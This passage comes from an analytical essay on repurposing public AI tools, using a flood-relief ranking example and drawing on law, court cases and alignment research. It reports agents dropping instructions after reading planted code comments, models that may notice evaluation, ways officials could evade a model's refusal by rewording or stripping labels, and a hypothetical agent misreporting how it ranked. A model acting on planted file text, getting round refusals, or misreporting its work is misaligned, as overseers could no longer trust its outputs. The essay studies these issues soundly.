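The pattern was clearest in GPT-5 mini, which obeyed the instruction to pass on personal details when the code had no comments but broke it almost every time when comments favoured privacy. In the test of efficiency against security, it went from always following the instruction to breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 also broke its instructions when comments favoured privacy or opposed putting passwords in the code, but it mostly followed the instruction to favour efficiency. Both models rarely abandoned privacy or security when the comments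 were against them.

Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drop instructions that oppose strongly held values more readily than instructions that support them. The evidence is good for GPT-5 mini and fairly good for Haiku 4.5, but Grok Code Fast 1 doesn't fit the pattern. Its clearest deliberate violations went in the other direction, when comments about usefulness persuaded it to stop anonymizing users' records.

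The agents may also have had a sensible reason to disobey. An employee who finds a notice in a file saying that auditors have objected to a practice and it must stop at once may conclude that their employer's wishes have changed. An agent that followed such a notice could be aligned in Christiano's sense, even though the experiment counted this as a violation. This doesn't fully explain why the opposite comments had so little effect on two of the models, unless those comments were less persuasive.

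If the pattern extends to public services, an agent told to rank districts by contribution might start to favour districts in danger once its files contained arguments for equal treatment. Residents of C couldn't rely on that, because Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone who can write in the files could use a model's values to manipulate it, for instance by inventing a security problem. A local official could invent a medical emergency to move a district up the list. The study covers only values related to safety, in small code projects, so it is unclear how far its findings apply to decisions about people.

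### How models rank people

Menon and colleagues tested a ranking of people by having models manage the queue in a simulated emergency room, with orders to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. New patients arrived at every step, and each critically ill patient had a 20% chance of dying per step. The administration sent messages pressing the models to put the sickest patients first.

The drift score was the number of mistakes in the queue's order divided by the number possible, where a mistake meant a departure from the insurance rule. Suppose two insured patients have minor injuries, and two others have no insurance, one of whom is critically ill. There are four ways to place an uninsured patient above an insured one. A model that moves the critically ill patient to the front makes two of these mistakes and scores 0.5. A model that leaves that patient at the back gets a perfect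 score of 0, though the patient has a 49% chance of dying within three steps.

Five of the seven newer models mostly kept to the insurance rule under pressure. The exceptions were the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted from the rule, nearly all of them returned to it. These results are good by the standard of reliability, which Menon and colleagues were studying, but bad for an uninsured patient.

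The experiment used only five runs per test and no real patients. In other tests in the same study, some models showed signs of recognising that researchers were evaluating them, so they might behave differently in a hospital. The two models that drifted may have done so out of concern for the sick or because they lost track of the rule. But the results give little reason to expect that a model would reliably resist an order to rank people by something other than need.

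A model's own preferences matter more when nobody gives it a rule. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that large language models have coherent value systems that emerge in training and do more than repeat biases in the data. Part of its analysis covers exchange rates, or how much of one thing a model would give up for another. Researchers can also examine how a model trades off human lives in one place against lives in another.

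A hidden exchange rate between lives could change the ranking in the flood example. Protecting A avoids 6.0 expected deaths, protecting C avoids 4.0 and protecting B avoids 0.6. If a model counted one life in C as worth 1.5 lives in A, the two districts would tie, and any stronger preference for C would put it first. For B to tie with A, one life in B would have to count as ten in A. A mild preference that nobody wrote into the rule could therefore change which district comes first, while a large bias would be easier to notice.

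Researchers disagree about how stable such preferences are. Saebo and colleagues, reviewing earlier research on the values of language models, describe the results as mixed. Leading models seem to share some core values but apply them inconsistently across contexts. An exchange rate inferred from one set of questions may therefore not predict what the model does with a relief register. An agency could reduce this inconsistency by giving the model an explicit formula, but the model would then apply whatever formula the agency chose.

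### How far refusal would help

A developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can forbid the same uses in its terms of service. If the model refused to rank people by their contribution, that would at least interrupt the process. An official who hadn't thought about the change would learn that someone considered it serious, and the refusal could leave a record that a journalist or a court could find.

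A determined official would have several ways around a refusal. The simplest is to hide the purpose by removing the column names. The ranking is then just an instruction to divide one number by another and sort the results, which no sensible model would refuse. The official could also keep rewording the request, since only one attempt has to succeed. If each wording had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tried five would have a 41% chance of getting the list, and someone who tried 20 would have an 88% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one wording may also refuse similar ones.

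A model's refusal would matter most for work that a spreadsheet can't do, such as judging thousands of households from caseworkers' notes. To do that work, the model has to read about the people and apply the standard it was given, which makes the purpose harder to hide from it.

Training a model to refuse more often would also block useful work. The same request to sort people by relief cost can come from a nurse planning home visits or from an official planning cuts. A model that refused to rank people by cost could not have helped Obermeyer and colleagues examine the hospital tool for racial bias. Asking what the list is for would separate these cases better than refusing, as long as people answer honestly.

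### Should a company be able to refuse a government?

An elected government could object that a private company has no right to decide which public policies go ahead. Unlike a minister, the head of a software company can't be voted out and may live in another country. A company with the power to block a contribution ranking could also block a policy like FEMA's extra weight for damage in poorer areas, if its managers thought it was unfair to taxpayers.

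One reply is that the company only declines to help, and the government can still adopt the rule, hire its own programmers and sort the table. This is convincing when the government has other suppliers, but less so when one company's model runs most of the relief system and would take years to replace.

This kind of dependence also gives the company power after the government has signed the contract. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that work on alignment has paid too little attention to the relationship between developers and users. It focuses on AI assistants that people come to rely on while the developer keeps control of how they work. A flood agency could be in a similar position. If an update changed what the model refuses to do, the agency might find out in the middle of flood season.

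Defenders of refusal can also argue that winning an election doesn't entitle a government to do anything it likes to a minority. District C has 2,000 of the 9,000 residents in the three districts, so the other two could outvote it. Democracies normally leave it to courts to protect such minorities, and judges have a better claim to that role than software companies. But courts can be slow. In Arkansas, the order that barred the state from using the home-care formula for anyone came more than two years after the formula was introduced. A flood could reach C long before a court ruled on the list, and a company's refusal might delay the list until the ruling.

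The case for refusal is stronger if the company publishes what the system will refuse to do before a government buys it. Officials can then choose another supplier, and voters can ask why officials needed a different one. Secret resistance by the model would be much harder to defend. If an agent kept ranking by expected deaths while reporting that it had ranked by contribution, it might save lives in C that season, but officials could no longer trust any list it produced, including one meant to show where people were most likely to drown.

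## Can law hold a system to its original purpose?

If a law forbids a contribution ranking, a court could stop it even if no company or AI model refused to produce it. European law has the most direct rules on changes of purpose, so this section assumes that the government in the flood example is in the European Union. The GDPR, the privacy law at issue in the Austrian jobseeker case, would restrict how the government uses information about its residents, and the AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, would restrict its use of AI.

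### Reusing an evacuation register

Under purpose limitation, a rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, an organisation may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. Biega (2023), in *Data Repurposing through Compatibility*, explains that an organisation can still reuse data by asking people for consent, relying on exemptions for archives, research and statistics, or showing that the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

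Few residents of District C would consent to a ranking that puts them last, so the government would probably claim compatibility. Article 6(4) lists five things it must consider. The table applies them to a register of households that need help in an evacuation, comparing a modest new use with the contribution ranking:

| What the government must consider | Planning shelters for future floods | Ranking households by contribution |
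|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close, since both protect people from floods | Weak, since tax has no bearing on flood danger |
| Context in which it collected the data | Residents gave their details to get help | Residents gave their details to get help and could now lose it |
| Nature of the data | Health details, needed to equip the shelters | Care costs, which can reveal illness |
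| Consequences for residents | Better shelters | Later protection, or none |
| Safeguards | Planners can remove the names | The list has to identify each household |

The contribution ranking does badly on every point. Biega argues that an organisation should also ask what sensitive facts someone could predict from its data. Spending figures could be used to predict illness, since a man whose care suddenly costs the public $40,000 a year has probably fallen ill. The tax records would have to pass the same test, because people filed them so that the tax office could work out what they owed.

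The government has a stronger option than claiming compatibility. Under Article 6(4), a national law can also authorise an incompatible use if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests. These include budgetary matters, so a government short of money could ask parliament to permit the ranking. Residents could still argue in court that the law was disproportionate. Even if they lost, the government would have had to defend the ranking in public, which it avoids when a tool's purpose changes through small amendments.

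Regulators seem to have rarely used the compatibility test. In August 2023, Biega found only one case citing Article 6(4) in a database of GDPR penalties, and it involved an organisation that had not carried out the test. The count may understate enforcement, since a regulator can punish an incompatible use under Article 5(1)(b) alone. Biega suggests that a lack of detailed guidance may partly explain why the test is so rarely used.

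### Does a new model mean a new purpose?

The GDPR doesn't define repurposing. Training a model to predict a different target variable clearly counts, but Biega argues that smaller changes should also trigger the compatibility test, even when the task looks the same. An organisation might switch to a new algorithm, gain many users of a different kind, or merge two datasets about the same people. Any of these can produce results that people didn't expect when they handed over their data, or make it possible to infer sensitive facts about them.

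This approach would have caught the gradual version of the flood example early. Adding tax and spending records merged data from separate sources, so officials would have had to run the test while the tool still used flood forecasts. They would also have had to consider a new test when they removed the flood probability. Under a looser approach, that removal could pass as a privacy improvement because the tool then used less data.

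The drawback is the amount of paperwork. Developers retrain models often, and officials who have to approve new assessments each time may stop reading them. Biega proposes monitoring a system continuously and carrying out a full assessment only after a significant change.

Software can help monitor how data is used, but it can't decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. Biega tested whether a service could use 943 people's existing film ratings to recommend a new genre to them. One measure of the link between genres, the correlation between people's average ratings for each, was 0.61 for animated films and children's films. But adults who like animation may still be surprised to receive recommendations for children's films. It is also unclear how high the correlation would have to be to make two purposes compatible.

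The flood example shows the same weakness. Ranking the districts by lowest relief cost gives the same order as ranking them by contribution. The rank correlation is 1, so the two purposes would count as closely linked under a purely statistical test, and somebody has to ask what the lists are for.

### Europe's ban on social scoring

The AI Act bans some forms of social scoring in Article 5(1)(c). The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explains when the ban applies. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they are the most detailed account of how the Commission reads the law. A household contribution ranking would have to meet all of these conditions:

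| Condition | Does the household ranking meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Depends on the software |
| The system evaluates or classifies people or groups over a certain period | Probably, if it uses at least a year of records |
| It does so by their social behaviour or personal characteristics | Yes, since these include income and economic situation |
| The score leads to worse treatment | Yes, since low-ranked households wait longer |
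| The treatment is in a social context unrelated to the data, or is unjustified or disproportionate to people's behaviour | Probably |

The final condition can be met in either of two ways. One is the use of data from an unrelated part of life. The Commission's examples include a welfare agency that predicts fraud from whether people have an internet connection, and a labour agency that scores unemployed people using data such as marital status, chronic illness or addiction. Poland abandoned a similar system for unemployed people after it was ruled unconstitutional. Austria's jobseeker model also counted health, but only problems that limited someone's work, which are easier to connect with finding a job.

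The other alternative covers treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what someone did. In the Commission's example, a municipality scores how trustworthy its residents are and withdraws benefits from those with low scores. Residents' scores fall if they volunteer too little, return library books late or delay paying local taxes. A contribution ranking closely resembles this and is arguably harsher, because it can penalise someone who pays little tax after a stroke and hasn't misbehaved.

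Under the Commission's guidelines, preferential treatment for some people can mean less favourable treatment for others, for instance in priority for housing. This weakens the defence that the government is only rewarding taxpayers. The government could also cite the exception for lawful evaluations with a specific purpose, which allows a lender to check a borrower's income. The Commission makes that exception depend on relevant data and proportionate treatment. Income is relevant to whether someone can repay a loan, but it is hard to see how past taxes are relevant to who needs protection from a flood.

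It is less clear whether the ranking involves an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and dividing tax by spending is such a rule. The river model is clearly AI, but under the guidelines an AI system's output must be sufficiently important to the score.

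In the gradual version of the flood example, the ban may, oddly, have stopped covering the ranking when officials removed the river model's flood probability, because the ranking then no longer used any AI.

### Ranking districts instead of people

A government might also try to escape the ban by ranking districts. The ban covers groups of people as well as individuals, but the guidelines generally exclude scores for legal entities such as companies and public bodies, even if those scores indirectly affect people. One of the Commission's examples is a budget allocation that affects a municipality's residents.

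Despite the exclusion, the ban may still apply if an organisation's score adds up judgements about the people in it and directly affects them. The guidelines mention a school whose students have been evaluated on their behaviour. A ranking of local authorities by how well they maintain their drains would probably fall outside the ban. District C's score looks more like the school's, because it combines residents' taxes with the public spending they receive and determines whether their homes get protection. However, the Commission says each case needs its own assessment.

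The GDPR is weaker here, because it protects information about identifiable people. Once officials have turned household records into district averages, the averages are usually no longer personal data, and producing statistics is one of the purposes the GDPR treats as compatible. The two laws therefore cover different versions of the ranking:

| | Households | Districts |
|---|---|---|
| A formula written by people | GDPR | Possibly neither law |
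| A model that predicts contribution | GDPR and AI Act | AI Act, if the score reflects residents' characteristics |

The district list in the flood example falls into the gap. Residents might still have a case under their country's constitution, or under discrimination law if the ranking disadvantaged old or disabled people.

The ban also doesn't distinguish between scores that hurt poor people and scores that help them. If a European agency used AI to give extra weight to damage in poorer areas, as FEMA did with a formula, it would treat richer groups less favourably because of their income. But it could at least cite how badly a flood hurts each group as a reason for the difference.

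### Who is responsible for a changed purpose?

The AI Act also regulates changes of purpose that it doesn't ban. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider is usually the company that developed the system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the amended provision, sets out when a deployer takes over the provider's duties. This happens, for example, when a deployer changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes "high-risk", a legal category for uses that can seriously affect people. The high-risk uses listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, include judging who is eligible for essential public assistance and setting priorities for emergency services.

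Suppose a company sells a tool that maps where water will go, and the government uses it to decide which households get relief payments. Under the Act, the government becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to manage its risks, document how it works, arrange human oversight and check that it meets the Act's requirements. The original company is no longer responsible for that system but has to help, for instance by disclosing known faults and giving technical access for testing. The company doesn't have this duty if it clearly stated that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system. Such a statement makes the new use harder for the government but doesn't prevent it.

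Small differences in use can determine whether these duties apply. The European Commission says the public assistance category doesn't cover a tool that suggests suitable support services to people, because the tool doesn't assess whether they are eligible. The category may also not cover a list that sets the order in which districts get levees, since individuals don't apply for levees.

Changes of purpose are harder to spot in general-purpose systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the regulation think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of such systems can be difficult to discern. If a language model's documents say that it analyses data, an official could argue that ranking a relief register falls within its intended purpose. More broadly, the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once it is in use. *Regulating AI Agents*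 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this assumption fails for agents that act and adapt on their own.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law of 8 July 2026, amended the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The December date covers uses such as judging eligibility for public assistance. Until then, a government that changes a tool's purpose in this way doesn't take on a provider's duties.

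The ban on social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025, but enforcement has been slower to start. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, says penalties became available on 2 August 2025. But the European Commission notes in a review of the Act that the rules on enforcing the ban apply only from 2 August 2026 and that countries were still choosing the authorities responsible. The power to impose fines has little effect without those authorities, so it is too early to judge from the number of penalties how strictly regulators will read the ban.

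### The Dutch court and SyRI

Before the AI Act existed, European judges had stopped a government from linking people's data. From 2014, Dutch law allowed public bodies to combine their records in a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. The law listed 17 categories of data they could use, including work, debts, housing and education. The software flagged people for investigation, and the government used it in poorer neighbourhoods.

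Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology to do it. But they found that the government had not struck the required fair balance between the system's benefits and its intrusion into people's lives.

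The main problem was that the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check how SyRI worked, and people could not tell why the system had flagged them or defend themselves. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would discriminate against people in poorer neighbourhoods, and found that without more openness nobody could verify whether it did. The court used principles from the GDPR, including purpose limitation, to help interpret Article 8. The government did not appeal.

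The SyRI judgment would give residents a strong case against a secret contribution ranking, but a weaker one against a public ranking. "Tax paid divided by spending received" is a much simpler rule than a fraud model, and a government could publish it in full. Residents would then have to persuade a court that the ranking was disproportionate even though the government was open about it. The Dutch judges didn't have to decide that question about SyRI, because their ruling rested largely on the system's lack of transparency.

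### Compatible purposes in the United States

American federal law has a similar idea of compatibility, but gives agencies more freedom to apply it. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally requires a federal agency to get a person's written consent before disclosing their record. One exception is for a "routine use", which the Act defines as one "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". The agency announces each routine use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and gives the public 30 days to comment.

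An agency therefore writes its own exceptions and publishes them in the Federal Register, which few flood victims read. Courts can still ask whether the purposes are compatible. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required a concrete relationship between the reason for collecting a record and the reason for disclosing it. An agency would struggle to show such a relationship between helping a family after a flood and deciding whether the family is worth protecting.

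The Act covers only citizens and permanent residents, so many migrants get no protection from it. It governs only federal agencies, so it wouldn't apply to a regional government like the one in the flood example. It also lets an agency share a record with any of its own officials who need it for their work, without announcing a routine use. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes both FEMA and the immigration agency ICE, has long treated itself as one agency for this purpose.

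In March 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It told agencies to remove internal rules that hinder the sharing of unclassified data and to seek full access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order can't override the Privacy Act and applies only as far as the law allows, but it discourages officials from asking why another agency wants their records.

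In 2025 the federal health department gave immigration officials data that Medicaid patients had provided to get care, and a group of states led by California sued. In August a federal judge temporarily blocked the use of those states' data for immigration enforcement. He objected that the agencies had abandoned a long-standing policy without a proper decision-making process, but he didn't hold that such sharing was always illegal.

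The agencies then explained their reasons, and in December 2025 the judge allowed them to share basic details such as addresses but still blocked more sensitive data. These rulings were preliminary, and later decisions can change them. They resemble the Arkansas home-care cases, in which the courts objected mostly to how the state had adopted and explained its formula. An agency that loses on such grounds can often try again after correcting its procedure or explanation. Meanwhile, migrants who have heard about the dispute may decide it is safer not to see a doctor.

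### What has stopped systems in practice

Laws are only one reason public bodies give up on automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. The researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They then counted the factors behind each decision and studied 12 cases, including SyRI, in more depth, with 23 interviews in all.

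| Factor | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
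| A company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The numbers add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors for each system, so a cancellation usually had more than one cause. In nine of the 19 cases counted as legal action, a city council banned facial recognition or predictive policing, often after years of campaigning. At most ten of the cancellations, about one in six, therefore involved a lawsuit or formal complaint.

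Many of these decisions came after the systems had caused harm. Agencies stopped 31 of them after putting them into use, nine after a trial and three during development. Bans or moratoriums blocked another 18 in advance. An Australian system that wrongly told welfare recipients they owed money ran for nearly four years, despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

The study can't show how likely a harmful system is to be stopped, because nobody knows how many similar systems are still running. It may also exaggerate the influence of journalists, since Redden and colleagues found many of their examples through news reports and could easily have missed systems that agencies quietly dropped. The count doesn't show which factor was decisive in each case, and it is too old to include any effect of the AI Act.

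Change of purpose isn't one of the categories. The most common factor, doubt about whether a system did what it was designed to do, would offer little protection against a contribution ranking that worked as the government wanted. Opponents would have to rely more on protest, the press and the courts, and would first have to find out that the ranking existed. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of government automated systems, which some cities already have. If an entry gave the system's purpose and the government had to update it after every change, a resident of District C could at least see when flood prediction was removed from the entry.

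## Can a system be built to resist a change of purpose?

Courts and regulators usually step in after a government has changed a tool's purpose. Engineers and managers can try to make the change harder beforehand, but a safeguard only helps if it protects a part of the system that the new purpose uses. The contribution ranking reuses the flood tool's joined data and allocation software but not its flood model, so safeguards on the flood model alone would not help.

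### Reading an objective as evidence

An objective function can fail because its designer didn't foresee a situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written objective as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the setting the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass and forgets about lava, so the objective includes no penalty for it. A robot that follows the objective literally may drive through lava. But an objective with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same routes on the designer's maps, so the tests can't show which of the two objectives the designer wanted.

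Let *o* be the objective the designer wrote and *w* a candidate for the true one. *V(w, o)* is the value, judged by *w*, of what the robot does in the test setting when it follows *o*. The method assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in their tests, which gives

P(w | o) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(w, o)) ÷ Z(w)

*P(w)* is how likely the candidate seemed beforehand, and β measures how skilled the designer is. *Z(w)* is the sum of the same exponential over every objective the designer could have written.

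Suppose a designer tests the flood tool on the three districts, where it can protect only one, and tells it to minimise expected deaths. The designer's true aim could be to save lives or to save property. Each death avoided, or each $10m of damage avoided, counts as one point, and β is 0.5. Minimising deaths would mean protecting A, which scores 6.0 points if the aim is to save lives and 1.2 if it is to save property. Minimising damage would mean protecting B, which scores 0.6 or 3.0 points respectively. The probability that a designer who wants to save lives would write the first objective is e^3 ÷ (e^3 + e^0.3), or 94%. A designer who wants to save property would write it by mistake 29% of the time. If both aims seemed equally likely beforehand, the tool should now assign a 76% probability to the aim being to save lives.

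If the objective left out income and every test district had the same average income, the tests can't show whether the designer wanted to favour rich districts, poor ones or neither. Any weight on income would add the same amount to the value of every plan. This would multiply the exponential and *Z(w)* by the same factor, which cancels out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this uncertainty with cautious planning, in which the robot picks the plan that does best under the least favourable candidate. Suppose the income score is 0 in the test districts, −1 in A and C, and 2 in B. The tool adds a possible weight on income to the expected deaths avoided:

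| Possible weight on income | Value of protecting A | Value of protecting B | Value of protecting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| −3 | 9.0 | −5.4 | 7.0 |
| Worst case | 3.0 | −5.4 | 1.0 |

The cautious choice is A, even though one of the candidates favours B. But the result depends on the zero point of the income scale. If a programmer sets B's income score to 0, the income scores for A and C become −3. The worst cases are then −3.0 for A, 0.6 for B and −5.0 for C, so the tool protects B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about this problem. In a preliminary comparison, they got the best results by setting zero at the average from the training setting, though they expect the right choice to vary.

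In the experiments, lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training map. With the method, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of ground. The method also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square and no indicator for lava. It did worse when software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. In that case, the method had to find an objective on the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned on the sorted labels, and work out how uncertain that objective was.

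These were small grid worlds with simple objectives. A robot that avoids unfamiliar things will also miss useful ones, avoiding a pot of gold as well as lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by letting designers write a separate objective for each of several environments and then combining them. A flood agency could write one objective for a coastal town and another for a mountain valley, which would reveal more about its aims than a single formula.

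Inverse reward design protects the allocation rule against honest mistakes, such as applying a formula in places its designer never considered, but not against an owner who writes a new objective. If officials tell the tool to rank these three districts by tax paid divided by spending received, their instruction is strong evidence that they want that ranking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. A question about income might make an official reconsider, but an official who had already decided would just answer it.

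### Making a model costly to retrain

Another line of research tries to make the model itself bad at other jobs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, trained image classifiers to do well on permitted data and badly on everything else. In its simplest form, their training minimises

error on permitted data − min(1, 0.1 × error on blocked data)

Training rewards the model for making mistakes on blocked data, but a cap keeps this reward from dominating the training. The full method also pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of data.

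Wang and colleagues tested the block on handwritten digits. A normal classifier trained on digits with varied backgrounds also recognised 97.0% of plain digits. With the block, its accuracy on plain digits fell to 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on the permitted digits fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%. In another version, the classifier worked well only on images with a faint pattern that its owner had added. They suggest that a company could use the method to stop people from using a recommendation system on teenagers when it was built for adults. This would guard against a change of population, but someone could still use the model's correct predictions about adults for a new purpose.

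An owner can also retrain a model for a new task. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method meant to make this so hard that starting from scratch would be easier. The method repeatedly simulates retraining the model for the blocked task, then adjusts the weights that retraining starts from so that the attempt fails, while keeping the model good at the permitted task.

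One way to measure whether the protection works is to give someone *n* examples of the blocked task, then compare the best result they can get from the protected model with the best they can get from a model whose settings are random. If the protected model does no better, it gives them no head start and the protection has worked.

In the test, a model had to recognise people's professions from short biographies but be useless for identifying their gender. It recognised professions well, and when retrained to identify gender, it did only about as well as a model trained from random settings. A simpler method that removed gender information without imitating the retraining had no apparent effect. The experiment used a very small language model, and the researchers had to know the blocked task in advance and have data for it. Blocking a contribution ranking this way could mean collecting the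 tax and spending records that residents would want to keep out of the tool.

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to models that classify or generate images. The method trains a model to perform as badly as possible on a forbidden task after simulated retraining on it, while keeping any loss of performance on the original task within a set limit. In the paper's tests, retraining a protected model took about as much effort as training a new one, or more.

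Later tests were less encouraging. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, compared five methods, including the original one and SOPHON. The table shows how accurately each protected model classified photographs from a blocked collection, before and after the most effective retraining. The attacks used only a tenth of the training data:

| Method | Before retraining | Retrained on permitted images | Retrained on blocked images |
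|---|---|---|---|
| Original non-transferable learning | 10% | 44% | 38% |
| CUTI-domain | 11% | 61% | 16% |
| H-NTL | 10% | 64% | 53% |
| SOPHON | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| CUPI-domain | 11% | 61% | 58% |

A model with no block scored 66%, and attackers could get close to that without using a single blocked image. The blocked models also failed on slightly altered copies of permitted images, so the attack taught them to give the same answer for the copy as for the original. This also restored much of their ability on the blocked collection. SOPHON did worst against retraining on blocked images, which its designers had tried to prevent. The comparison may be unfair to SOPHON, because Hong and colleagues gave every method the same training limit and note that SOPHON needs an extremely large amount of training.

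Research on language models has had similar trouble. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that repeating the attacks on two defences with different random seeds or training data overturned the original conclusions. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 models under nine kinds of attack, notes that results in this field are hard to compare because studies use such different attacks and measures. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make undoing them harder.

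Making a system harder to repurpose can still be useful, because a regional government may have little money and few programmers. Some owners also need to be able to retrain a model themselves. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes training only a small part of a network and keeping secret which part it is. A company could then adapt its flood model to a new river, while a customer who didn't know which part had been trained would find retraining much harder.

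A company can avoid part of the problem by never handing over the model. If customers send in data and receive predictions, the company can monitor their use and withdraw access. Casper and colleagues also suggest intervening in the training data, because knowledge a model never had is harder to recover. Filtering out whole scientific fields seems to have a more lasting effect than trying to remove simple tendencies, such as rudeness. A developer could leave household finances out of a relief model's training data, but a general language model could still read a tax record that an official gave it.

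### A minimum for every district

An allocation rule can include a limit that no objective may override. In the Netherlands, the minimum safety standard for people behind dikes works this way. For the three districts, the rule could be to maximise total benefit while keeping every resident's risk of dying in a flood this season at or below 1 in 1,000.

Assume that full protection costs $12m in each district, that partial protection reduces deaths in proportion to the money spent, and that the government has $18m. If *x* is the spending on a district in millions, *b* is the benefit per million and *r* is a resident's risk without protection, the problem is

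maximise b_A x_A + b_B x_B + b_C x_C

subject to x_A + x_B + x_C ≤ 18

and r_i × (1 − x_i ÷ 12) ≤ 0.001 in every district *i*, with each *x* between 0 and 12.

Without protection, the risk is 1.5 in 1,000 in A, 0.2 in B and 2.0 in C. A therefore needs at least $4m and C at least $6m, while B already meets the standard. The government can spend the other $8m however its objective directs:

| Objective | Minimum for everyone? | A | B | C | Expected deaths avoided |
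|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save lives | No | $12m | $0 | $6m | 8.0 |
| Save lives | Yes | $12m | $0 | $6m | 8.0 |
| Tax paid ÷ spending received | No | $6m | $12m | $0 | 3.6 |
| Tax paid ÷ spending received | Yes | $4m | $8m | $6m | 4.4 |

While the government is trying to save lives, the minimum doesn't reduce the number saved, because the best plan already meets it. After the switch to contribution, the minimum guarantees C the same $6m as before. But the switch adds 4.4 expected deaths and the minimum prevents only 0.8 of them, so spending the remaining money according to the new objective still does a lot of harm.

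A minimum standard of protection matters most when money is short. With a budget of $10m, meeting it would take all the money, so every objective would lead to the same plan. With $9m, no plan could meet it, and the software should report this instead of dropping the minimum without notice. Officials would then have to decide openly whose protection falls below the standard.

Officials could also weaken the limit by changing the numbers in it. Raising the permitted risk from 1 to 2 in 1,000 would remove the guarantee for all three districts. Lowering C's estimated death rate from 0.8% to 0.4% would remove the guarantee for C. Setting the permitted risk in law and having someone outside the flood agency estimate the death rates would help prevent such changes.

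The rule could instead ban certain inputs, such as tax records. This would stop the simplest version of the contribution ranking, but officials could get the same order by sorting districts from lowest relief cost to highest, using data the flood agency needs anyway. A guaranteed minimum is harder to evade because it restricts what happens to people, whatever data the ranking uses.

### Keeping less data, or keeping it apart

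The government could make its records about people harder to reuse by keeping the flood register separate from tax and spending records, storing only district averages, or deleting household details after each flood season.

Storing names separately from other records gives limited protection. An agency can replace names with random codes, but an evacuation register and a tax office both need addresses, and anyone with access to both sets of records could use those addresses to identify people again. Separate storage would still turn a quick change to a formula into a project that needs staff, time and another department's cooperation, giving people more chances to notice it.

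District averages make it impossible to rank households from the flood tool's own data, but they can still be used to rank districts. They also make vulnerable people harder to find. Suppose district C has 800 homes, and in 60 of them someone can't leave without help. Ten rescue crews with a list of addresses could visit all 60 in half an hour, spending five minutes at each door. If they knew only that such homes make up 7.5% of the district, they would have to knock on every door, which would take nearly seven hours. That may be possible with a day's warning but not if the water arrives in three hours.

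Deleting the register each year has a similar drawback, because people would have to sign up again. If four in five did, the crews would have no record of 12 of the 60 homes. People too ill to fill in a form may be the most likely to miss the deadline. Deletion also removes evidence. Arkansas could not explain its home-care hours after losing the data behind them, and the study that found racial bias in the American hospital tool depended on old patient records.

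A better compromise might be to let the fire service hold the addresses and open them only after a flood warning, with a record of everyone who looks at them. Auditors could keep a sealed copy for a fixed period. The government would still need to trust whoever holds the keys, and a determined minister could order that person to hand over the data.

### Asking for permission again

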